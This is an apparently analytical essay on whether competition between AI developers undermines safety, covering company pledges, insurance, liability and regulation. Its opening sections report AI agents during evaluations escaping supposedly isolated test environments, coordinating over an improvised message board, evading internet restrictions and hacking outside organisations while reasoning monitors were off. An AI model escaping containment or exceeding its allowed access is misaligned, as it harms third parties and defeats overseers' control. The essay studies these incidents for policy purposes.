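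Anthropic made a simpler version of this mistake. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, researchers at Anthropic first took it as proof that their own approach was safer, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. They knew of no such breach at Anthropic, mostly because nobody had looked for one. Staff then reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations.

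### Tests that reached outside systems

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested the agents' environment and believed it kept them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for these tests and was not running the monitors that check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

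The agents got onto the internet, exchanged information and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a smaller part.

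Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

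OpenAI acted quickly once it knew, but it could have known much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and one of them using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing, but the people leading that response did not know about the message board. OpenAI estimates that its reasoning monitors, had they been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It has since improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate may overstate how well they would have worked at the time.

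Three other developers made similar disclosures within two months, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date:

- **Anthropic, 30 July.** Anthropic and Irregular, a start-up that ran tests with it, thought they had cut the test systems off from the internet, but had left them connected by accident. Anthropic found the three breaches itself in the review that followed OpenAI's disclosure. The faulty tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the earliest breach may have gone unreported for three months or more. In September Anthropic disclosed another case.
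- **Meta, 5 August.** Meta's Muse model hacked another company during tests that Irregular was running. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access. KTVU dates the announcement but not the hack and doesn't identify who discovered it, so the length of the delay is unclear.
- **Google, 18 September.** Gemini had broken into three companies in May, during a test of its cybersecurity abilities. Google disclosed this about four months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Presumably Google too had expected the test to stay within its limits.

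In September a coalition of outside AI researchers said it had evidence that OpenAI's agents were also behind an attack on a popular software service in May. If the coalition is right, the agents attacked an outside company weeks before OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

The incidents that the companies have confirmed all happened during tests, most of which were meant to measure how dangerous the models were. A rule that only required more testing could have made such accidents more likely, so a testing rule would also need to cover how developers contain a model while they test it.

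### Did competition cause these failures?

The incidents show that four companies misjudged a risk, but they don't show whether competition was the cause. Most of the evidence that it was comes from insiders. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, left in 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Windows Central, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*). The Financial Times' sources said much the same in 2025. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared that it and its competitors were building AI that could destroy humanity, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of cutting corners in pursuit of market share. Both companies had filed to go public in June, in the weeks when OpenAI was missing the warnings.

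This testimony deserves some weight because it comes from people who worked inside two rival companies and has been consistent since 2024. Some of the current employees who have raised alarms also own shares that bad news could devalue. However, people who resign over safety are not typical of staff, and most of them describe their company's priorities only in general terms. None of them has explained why anyone made a particular decision about the Hugging Face tests. Hindustan Times also reports that some critics see AI executives' warnings as marketing. That may be true of executives, but marketing is an unlikely motive for an anonymous tester who complains about having too little time.

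The incidents have plausible explanations other than pressure to release. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never meant for public release, so no launch date depended on it. OpenAI blames unknown software flaws, a failure to extend monitoring to internal tests, and staff who did not pass on what they had seen. Irregular was involved in the faulty tests at both Anthropic and Meta, which looks more like a sign of an immature testing field than of two companies separately giving in to pressure. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, which suggests that even careful evaluators with no model to sell don't yet know how to measure these systems.

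These explanations don't rule out competition as a cause. A company in less of a hurry could have extended its monitoring before running the tests, or spent June investigating what its agents had done in May. Immature methods are also more dangerous when models improve faster than the methods do, and how fast models improve depends partly on competition.

To settle the matter for OpenAI, an investigator would need to know why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June and whether anyone mentioned the schedule. The alert came one day after OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). The timing is weak evidence at most, since different people may have handled the launch and the alert. OpenAI commissioned an outside investigation from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July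 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June. On present evidence, competition probably contributed to shorter testing and may have contributed to the incidents, but nobody has shown that it caused any of them.

### The most optimistic firm decides

Harmful releases would happen even if every firm cared only about the public good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates, with some random error, whether the step would do more good than harm. If the step is in fact harmful, most members may see this and hold back, but it still goes ahead if just one is too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

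Suppose five firms each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one releases is about 67%. With *N* firms and an error rate of *p*, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Commercial pressure makes a dangerous release more likely by raising each firm's error rate. If that rate rose from 20% to 30% at five firms that err independently, the chance of at least one dangerous release would rise from 67% to 83%. A modest bias that would be hard to detect in any one company can therefore matter a good deal across the industry.

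The 67% is too high if the firms tend to make the same mistakes. If all five relied on one test and always reached the same verdict, they would all be wrong together 20% of the time, so the chance of at least one dangerous release would be 20%. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 44%. Real developers are probably somewhere between always agreeing and judging independently, because they use many of the same public benchmarks and have sometimes used the same contractor, as Anthropic and Meta did.

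Shared errors make it less likely that any dangerous model is released, but they don't lower the average number of dangerous releases. That average is one in all three versions of the example, since five firms each have a 20% chance. When a shared error does lead to a dangerous release, all five models are on the market at once. This is worse than independent errors if each extra model adds a lot of harm, and better if the first release causes most of the harm.

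A well-meaning firm could correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking how safe its model would look if every other firm had decided to hold back. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, someone deciding alone should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. In a group of two, each member should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and in a group of four, at least 1. So the more firms there are, the more cautious each should be. But more rivals also mean a greater risk of losing customers while waiting, which pushes firms to release sooner.

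The unilateralist's curse model fits AI releases only roughly. It assumes that a release is equally good or bad whichever firm makes it, but one developer's safeguards may be much better than another's. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises the broader objection that history gives little support to deferring to a cautious majority, which Bostrom and colleagues concede. This objection doesn't dispute the arithmetic, which assumes that the AI system is in fact too dangerous to release. But if most of the releases that firms disagree about turn out to be beneficial, the public gains when the most optimistic firm ignores the others' doubts.

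The curse also works in reverse when any one of several parties can block a release. If five reviewers each had a veto and an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, they would block 67% of safe models.

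## Commercial reasons for caution and the record of company commitments

Some commercial pressures discourage hasty releases. A bank that uses a chatbot to advise customers loses money when the chatbot gives bad advice, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Researchers with scarce skills can choose a careful employer. Insurers can charge a careless firm more or refuse to cover it, and investors lose money when a scandal brings lawsuits. How well these pressures work depends largely on who gets hurt when a model fails.

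### Who pays for a safer model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing companies. Suppose the companies are travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, this damages the agency's reputation but not the developer's. Each agency can make such accidents rarer by training the model further on its own data. The developer can make them rarer for every agency by doing more safety training before it sells access. It has a reason to do so even though accidents don't damage its own reputation, because a safer model saves the agencies money and the developer can negotiate higher fees that give it part of the saving.

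In the model, an agency's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *k* is the amount of safety data the agency collects and *n* is the amount the developer collects. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's data carries over to the agency's work, and *β* measures how quickly accidents decrease as data grows. Accidents cost more when *b* is higher, and *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training. Each agency adds data until another example would cost more than it saves. If the developer collects more data, the agencies collect less, but the total never falls.

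Competition between the agencies leads each to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The agency counts this as a gain, but for the group it is partly a transfer from one agency to another. Under Tsoy's formulas, with five agencies, *β* = 1 and products about halfway between unrelated and identical, each agency's safety level is about 53% above the level that would maximise joint profit.

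Adding competitors doesn't always make the chatbots safer. If the number of agencies in the same example grows from two to five, each sells less, so avoiding accidents is worth less to it, and the safety level it aims for falls by about 17%. If the developer has enough customers, the effect reverses, because its training serves all of them and it may do so much that they need to do none.

The developer tends to collect too little safety data because it keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose it charges a subscription, captures half the gain from a safer model, and *ρ* is 0.5. It then collects about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for it and its customers together, as long as the agencies are still adding their own. The agencies make up the difference at greater expense. They would all be better off if they jointly paid the developer to collect more, but each negotiates its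 fee separately.

The rivals in Tsoy's model are the developer's customers, so its results don't rule out a race between developers. Banks, for example, can compete to offer the most reliable chatbot while OpenAI and Anthropic compete to release first. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows. A business customer such as a travel agency has little reason to pay extra for an AI model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

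### Accidents that markets neglect

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts accidents by their size and by whether the victim is a customer. These are some of the AI examples:

| | Customers are harmed | Other people are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A user follows a model's faulty advice | A model reproduces a stranger's copyrighted work |
| **Rare, with losses above $100 million** | An AI coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a core technology platform | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes |

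Markets are most effective at preventing accidents that harm customers, because customers pay less for a product they expect to harm them. For example, made-up answers from chatbots slow the adoption of AI in finance, so a developer that eliminated them would win business. Markets are less effective when customers can't tell how safe a product is.

People who never bought the product can't switch to a competitor. The main financial reason to protect them is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Liability is weakest against rare disasters, because preventing one doesn't increase a developer's sales this year. Trout adds that an unprofitable start-up is more likely to worry about falling behind its rivals than about a lawsuit over a disaster that may never happen. The example of a model that commits crimes while still in testing now looks prescient, because OpenAI's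 agents broke into Hugging Face the following year, though no one has reported losses of $100 million.

Trout argues that developers neglect catastrophic risks, citing reports of rushed testing and OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on the control of future superhuman systems. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included biased AI decisions, about as many experts wanted more priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that rare disasters are the most neglected risk. The survey is thin support for this because it recorded experts' opinions about research priorities, not what companies spend.

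An insurer could correct some of this neglect because it has no stake in which developer wins the race. It can inspect a developer's safety practices, charge more if they are poor, and pay for research that no single developer would fund. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. But a developer with insurance stands to lose less of its own money, so it may take less care. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's demands outweigh that effect.

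Insurers also don't cover the accidents that markets neglect most. Trout finds that existing policies probably cover most of the small harms AI has caused so far, although more insurers are now excluding AI. The policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers also cap what they pay on a single claim. A developer that makes a catastrophe less likely therefore gets almost no discount on its premiums.

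Trout's remedy is a law requiring the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own together. This would cover only about $20 billion, which Trout takes to be the most that commercial insurers could bear. In 2025 it seemed plausible that a $20 billion bill would bankrupt several AI start-ups, though possibly not Anthropic. Anthropic has since raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI, so it could probably pay. That gives it a stronger financial reason to prevent harms of up to tens of billions of dollars, but not harms too large for it to pay for. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would presumably benefit from wider use of AI insurance, though it did not fund the paper.

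A scandal could make investors demand more care, but the firm responsible would bear only part of the damage. An AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, would hurt the reputation of every developer, including the careful ones.

### The race to the top

The argument that employees can spread good practice comes mainly from Amodei, who has recruited thousands of candidates to Anthropic. He writes that many joined because of a particular responsible practice. When candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that after a few have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

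The argument that a careful developer can make its rivals safer doesn't depend on those rivals caring about safety. A company that ignores a popular practice loses engineers to one that has adopted it, so competition for staff spreads the practice. Copying a safety technique is also cheaper than inventing one. If Anthropic pays to develop a technique and publishes it, a rival can use it without repeating the research or risking failure. When Anthropic publishes an analysis of its own models' dangers, journalists and legislators can ask other developers why they haven't done the same. These effects can begin without a new law, and they can reach a company that would never sign a voluntary agreement, because it still has to hire. If they are strong enough, a careful developer lowers the risk from every company's models, which would justify its decision to build frontier models itself.

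There is some evidence that one company's safety policy can lead others to adopt their own. Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had since released similar policies. Anthropic had meant its policy to put pressure on them. But governments also wanted such policies, and secured promises of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so Anthropic's example was probably only part of the reason.

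However, a company has to stay near the front of the field to get others to follow its example. Amodei concedes that this influence is stronger for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Talented researchers tend to want to work on the best models, and customers tend to want to buy them. To keep both, a developer has to train its next model about as soon as its rivals do. Its progress also gives those rivals a reason to hurry.

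Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better safety practice. Encouraging both would be worthwhile if the best current safety practice were good enough to make such a system safe, but Mowshowitz thinks it is woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can exert some of this influence from second place. That weakens the case for leading, though nobody has measured how much influence Anthropic would lose by slowing down.

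Candidates can also send misleading signals. Someone who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't care about, and rivals may then overestimate its importance. Mowshowitz raises this possibility but expects the effects to be good on the whole. Candidates' limited view of a company may be a more serious problem. They can compare published policies, but they can't know whether staff follow up strange entries in a test log, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face breach.

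Anthropic once tried restraint without being in the lead. TIME reports that the company finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, which is good evidence that it was willing to lose money for the sake of caution. Anthropic had only about 50 staff at the time, so its failure to hold others back is weak evidence of what a better-known company could achieve.

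### Promises that companies revised

The first safety frameworks were meant to be revised. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that waiting for a mature understanding of AI risk could take decades. He thought companies should instead publish rough commitments, try them, and fix what goes wrong, as they do with their products. Critics should look at how often a company revises its framework and whether it eventually answers the questions it left open.

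On this view, a company can change a promise without breaking it. But how often a company revises its framework may not show whether it is learning from experience or finds its promise inconvenient. It helps to ask what the company had learned, and whether it changed the promise before or after the promise began to restrict it.

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4.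 The original promise had also required "warning sign evaluations", tests to show when a model was approaching that level, and these were still missing.

If Anthropic's account is right, it changed the rules about seven months before the release, which is better than changing them afterwards. However, few outsiders could have noticed, because Anthropic didn't mention dropping the promise in the main list of changes on its website. It did discuss the change in a marked-up copy of the policy on the same page.

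The more important change came in February 2026, with version 3.0. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Semafor reported, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. According to WPXI, Amodei thinks American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the pledge would hardly ever apply.

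In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had already added a provision that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

The companies' promises to governments in Seoul contained no such exception. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The promise was voluntary, with no penalty for breaking it, and each company could choose its own thresholds. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a policy that lets a company without a significant lead keep developing a model that lacks adequate safeguards.

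### Why conditional promises unravel

A developer has an understandable reason to make its promises conditional on what its rivals do. If it stops alone, it loses customers, and the public still faces the danger from its rivals' models, as in the earlier two-firm example. It may also lose influence over the other developers. A board could sincerely want the whole industry to be careful and still refuse to bind only its own company.

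But if every developer makes the same exception, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them. Suppose five developers each promise to keep strict safeguards unless a rival releases a model without comparable ones. In a given year, each has a 10% chance of releasing such a model for reasons of its own. If those chances are independent, any one developer has about a 34% chance of seeing at least one of its four rivals do this. It may then relax its own safeguards, which gives the remaining developers another reason to relax theirs.

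The same thing can happen by mistake if one of two developers with equally good safeguards wrongly believes the other's are weaker and relaxes its own. The other then has a real reason to relax its safeguards too. OpenAI's promise to confirm and announce any change should make such mistakes less likely, but OpenAI would still be interpreting evidence about a competitor while under commercial pressure.

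A pledge to slow down only if everyone else does has a different weakness, because a single refusal can stop it from taking effect. In June 2026, the critical technology blog techtrenches.dev described one such Anthropic pledge as a promise that "never has to be kept". This is too dismissive if the rivals want to slow down and only doubt each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can either race or hold back, such a promise could help those rivals settle on restraint, but it would not persuade a firm that prefers to race.

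### What restraint cost in 2026

Developers did make sacrifices for safety in 2026, and Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos may have been the largest. In April, Anthropic called the model too dangerous for the public and limited access. Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to techtrenches.dev. Outsiders could see that Mythos was not on general sale, but they cannot check when it was ready or how far ahead it was. The restriction was also imperfect, because an unauthorised group got access on the day Anthropic announced the model.

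OpenAI twice paused training after its agents had escaped their test environments. In August, Axios reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared the company's latest models for deployment. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after another agent got around its internet restrictions, and that the pause would last until the company was confident in additional safeguards. The two-week pause was short even for an industry in which rivals are a few months apart, but the open-ended one could have put OpenAI at a much greater disadvantage. Outsiders knew about both pauses mainly because OpenAI announced them, and they could not observe the training themselves.

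OpenAI also gave up plans to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship, on the eve of its developer conference in September. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), a Brazilian report, attributes the decision to worse results in safety tests, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI lost a launch when developers were paying attention. Anyone could confirm that the model did not appear, but the test results that would justify the decision came from inside the company. The cancellation did not stop OpenAI from developing better models, since its published measurements included a GPT-6.2 by November.

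Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, from November to January, was unusual because it did not follow an accident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei said no safety incident or credible concern about one prompted the delay. The extra time helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company says it will wait longer if the work is not good enough by January.

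Amodei says a six-week delay is substantial because the leading American developers are so close together. His claim gets some support from METR's recent estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that pace, six weeks of progress equals about 12 weeks at the old rate, with a range of 8 to 18. But the delay affects only one part of development. As techtrenches.dev points out, Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The delay will put Anthropic at a disadvantage later, when the delayed model would otherwise have been ready.

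Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models, as The Straits Times confirms. The release pause could cost more per week than the training delay because it withholds finished models from paying customers.

The 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research is probably less of a burden. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Staff will therefore feel the lack of the newest version, but they can still use the previous one. The rule is also the hardest to check. Anthropic decides what counts as exempt safety work, and techtrenches.dev notes that Amodei doesn't say in his essay whether anyone outside the company will check its logs or count the days. An embedded evaluator could do both.

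### The prospectus and the share price

Anthropic disclosed the training delay in its share prospectus of 26 October, before Amodei's essay brought it to wider attention on 30 November. According to techtrenches.dev, the company wrote that it had recently chosen to put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The company listed the delay among the risks to investors, next to a warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

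The prospectus is better evidence than the essay that the delay is real, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors in a prospectus. For this reason, even the blog, which is scathing about Anthropic, accepts that the company moved something. But Anthropic is still the only source for the original start date and the reasons for changing it. The blog also expresses suspicion that the company times its warnings to coincide with launches and fundraising, but says it can't prove this.

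Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, to $106.45. One could take this as a sign that investors reward caution, but there are several reasons not to:

- Investors had been able to read about the delay for five weeks, including before the shares began trading on 19 November. They may have been reacting to something else in the essay, or to other news.
- MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. The shares were up about 8% in early trading, so roughly half of the gain came later in the day.
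- The stock had been public for only 11 days and was volatile. It had fallen below its offer price of $83 the week before.

The rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious threat to Anthropic's business. They may have liked the caution, or they may have thought that six weeks would make little difference to profits. The share price doesn't show which explanation is right, and only the first would give other developers a reason to copy Anthropic.

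### Agreeing on common limits

Firms that are reluctant to slow down alone could try to agree on a limit. Employees of frontier developers discussed this in an open letter in July 2026. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers commit to common limits on their models' capabilities. Developers would not cross the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*.

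Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and lower numbers mean better prediction. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for its models, measured on a fixed sample of its internal code. Exame gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki expects important new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He has not proposed that range as the limit.

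Comparing developers on this scale is difficult because they divide text differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 100 on the logarithmic scale. If the first divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 130, they score 1.0 and 0.77 per token. The second looks much closer to the limit, though it is no better at prediction. Measuring the error per character would remove this distortion, but the developers would also have to test on the same text, and they are unlikely to share their internal code for this.

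A limit on perplexity alone would also have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Almost all of the improvement in that period came from training after pretraining, which perplexity does not capture. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 scores much better than GPT-5.2. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, and Mowshowitz still considers it useful. But the proposal has only a candidate test and a rule about what happens at the limit. It has no agreed pass mark, and no other developer had signed up when Pachocki published it.

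The proposal did have a drawback for OpenAI, because competitors can see from the figures how its pretraining is going. In some of the models discussed earlier, such openness makes restraint easier to sustain, since a firm can see whether its rivals are pulling ahead. OpenAI's proposal would have that effect only if its rivals published comparable figures too.

Competition law could hinder an agreement. It generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell, because such agreements usually harm customers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists limits on output and the exchange of commercially sensitive information among the possible problems with cooperation on AI safety. A joint pause or a capability limit might be treated as a limit on output, and private talks about unreleased models might involve sensitive information. Felstead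 argues that the possibility of legal action may deter companies even from cooperation that the law would allow. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination were allowed.

Competition law has not stopped cooperation altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum share information under a voluntary agreement. These arrangements don't restrict what each firm sells, so they are less risky legally than an agreement to hold models back. Competition authorities would have good reason to look closely at such an agreement. A pause that gives researchers time to make models safer also reduces competition between the companies, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which effect the companies wanted. Felstead proposes new legislation and official guidance that would protect genuine safety work while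 keeping the ban on ordinary cartels.

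## Why a binding government rule could change the incentives

A law can change what a firm gains from brief testing without requiring rivals to trust each other or to risk a competition case. In the earlier two-firm example, each firm earns 3.4 more by testing briefly, whatever the other does. Suppose a law fines any firm that releases a model without full testing. If regulators catch every violation, a fine above 3.4 makes full testing the better choice for both firms. If they catch half, the fine must exceed 6.8, and if they catch one in ten, it must exceed 34, more than twice what a firm can earn from the release. Outsiders see little of how AI companies test, so better detection may be more practical than very large fines.

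If the fine is high enough, both firms test fully, neither pays it, and each earns 9.8 instead of 9.2. A firm may sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone, because it would earn only 5.8 if it tested fully and the other firm did not. Other people gain much more than the firms do, since the harm they can expect from the two models falls from 14.4 to 3.6.

President Trump was skeptical when Amodei and other AI executives called for slower development in September. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In the example, the rule raises both firms' profits, but that depends on the cost of complying. If full testing also costs each firm 2 in staff and computing power, each earns 7.8 with the rule and 9.2 without it, so both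 would oppose it. The fine would also have to be higher, above 5.4 if detection were certain. Firms' support is a poor guide to a rule's value. This one would be worth having despite their opposition, because other people would gain 10.8 and the two firms together would lose 2.8.

### Fines and lawsuits

Liability could produce the same result without anyone inspecting the tests, because a firm that expects to pay for a disaster has its own reason to prevent one. For liability alone to deter brief testing, the firm must expect to bear more than 133 of the 200 in harm. It already bears 20, so liability must add more than 113 in expected damages. Even if courts can order the firm to pay the other 180, victims would have to win about 63% of the time.

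A firm with assets of 100 cannot lose more than 100. If it tests only briefly, it earns 4 in extra revenue but raises its chance of disaster by three percentage points, which adds at most 3 to its expected losses. The firm therefore expects to gain at least 1 from brief testing, even if it could be sued for more than 100.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

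Liability works better where firms know more than the regulator, because it lets them choose their precautions. Suppose full testing costs 2 and cuts the chance of disaster from 4% to 1%, which prevents 6 in expected harm. If the true chances are a tenth as high, the same testing prevents only 0.6, less than it costs. A regulator who can't distinguish these cases will require the same test in both. If we ignore the prize for speed, a firm that can distinguish them and expects to pay for the harm will test fully only in the first.

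Developers know more about their models than officials do, but their advantage is probably smaller than in most industries. OpenAI's staff didn't foresee the break-in at Hugging Face despite earlier warnings, and even careful evaluators struggle to measure what the newest models can do. A government may also know more than any developer about who wants to attack a power grid and how.

Companies' limited ability to pay is a strong reason not to rely on liability to prevent catastrophes. Even with the money from its share sale, Anthropic could not pay for the damage from a pandemic.

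A company may also escape a lawsuit. Shavell points out that this happens when the harm is spread thinly over many victims, appears years later, or is hard to trace. A business may never learn that the person who broke into its network used an AI model, let alone which company made it. The Hugging Face breach was easier to trace because the victim noticed it and OpenAI took responsibility, but Google kept quiet about Gemini's break-ins for months.

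Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while a regulator must also check careful firms. This advantage is smaller than usual for frontier AI because there are so few developers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's legislative proposal, counts roughly five and estimates that a draft House bill would give CAISI about $100 million a year. That is about $20 million per developer. The figure excludes companies' compliance costs and the public's loss if useful models were released later, either of which could be larger.

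By Shavell's criteria, liability suits everyday harms such as a chatbot's bad advice, where the victim knows whom to sue and the developer can pay. The case for regulation is stronger for rare disasters. Shavell concluded that the two are best used together. For example, liability offsets 3 of the 4 that the firm with assets of 100 gains from brief testing, so a fine just above 1 is enough to deter it if regulators catch every violation. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* makes a related argument for strengthening CAISI, that federal testing can prevent harm and reduce reliance on accountability afterwards.

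### What governments can do that companies can't

A fine works in the two-firm example only if the law covers both firms. Otherwise the firm it covers loses business to the other. Government has an inherent advantage here because only a state can impose a rule on a company that refuses to agree to one. But a state has little power over a foreign developer that doesn't want to do business there, and no law can recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's global affairs chief, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that compatible international standards will be necessary.

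Governments can also force companies to hand over evidence and punish them for lying. An official with a subpoena could have demanded OpenAI's records from May and June, which the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach didn't cover. But officials have this power only where a statute grants it, and it achieves little if they don't know which records to ask for.

The government also has the advantage of access to secret information. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the company's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, lists classified intelligence, expertise in weapons of mass destruction and secure computing among the capabilities no private company can replicate. If a model gives a partial recipe for a pathogen, someone who knows what a hostile group already has can judge much better whether the missing steps matter.

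The government holds this knowledge by nature, but CAISI's testers may not be able to use it. Khan notes that they would need security clearances, and that other agencies would need channels for sending them classified material. Working arrangements for this don't yet exist. An evaluator also needs model access, up-to-date methods and staff who have worked at frontier developers, and the government is short of all three. It could obtain them, but to hire those staff CAISI would have to compete with the companies' salaries.

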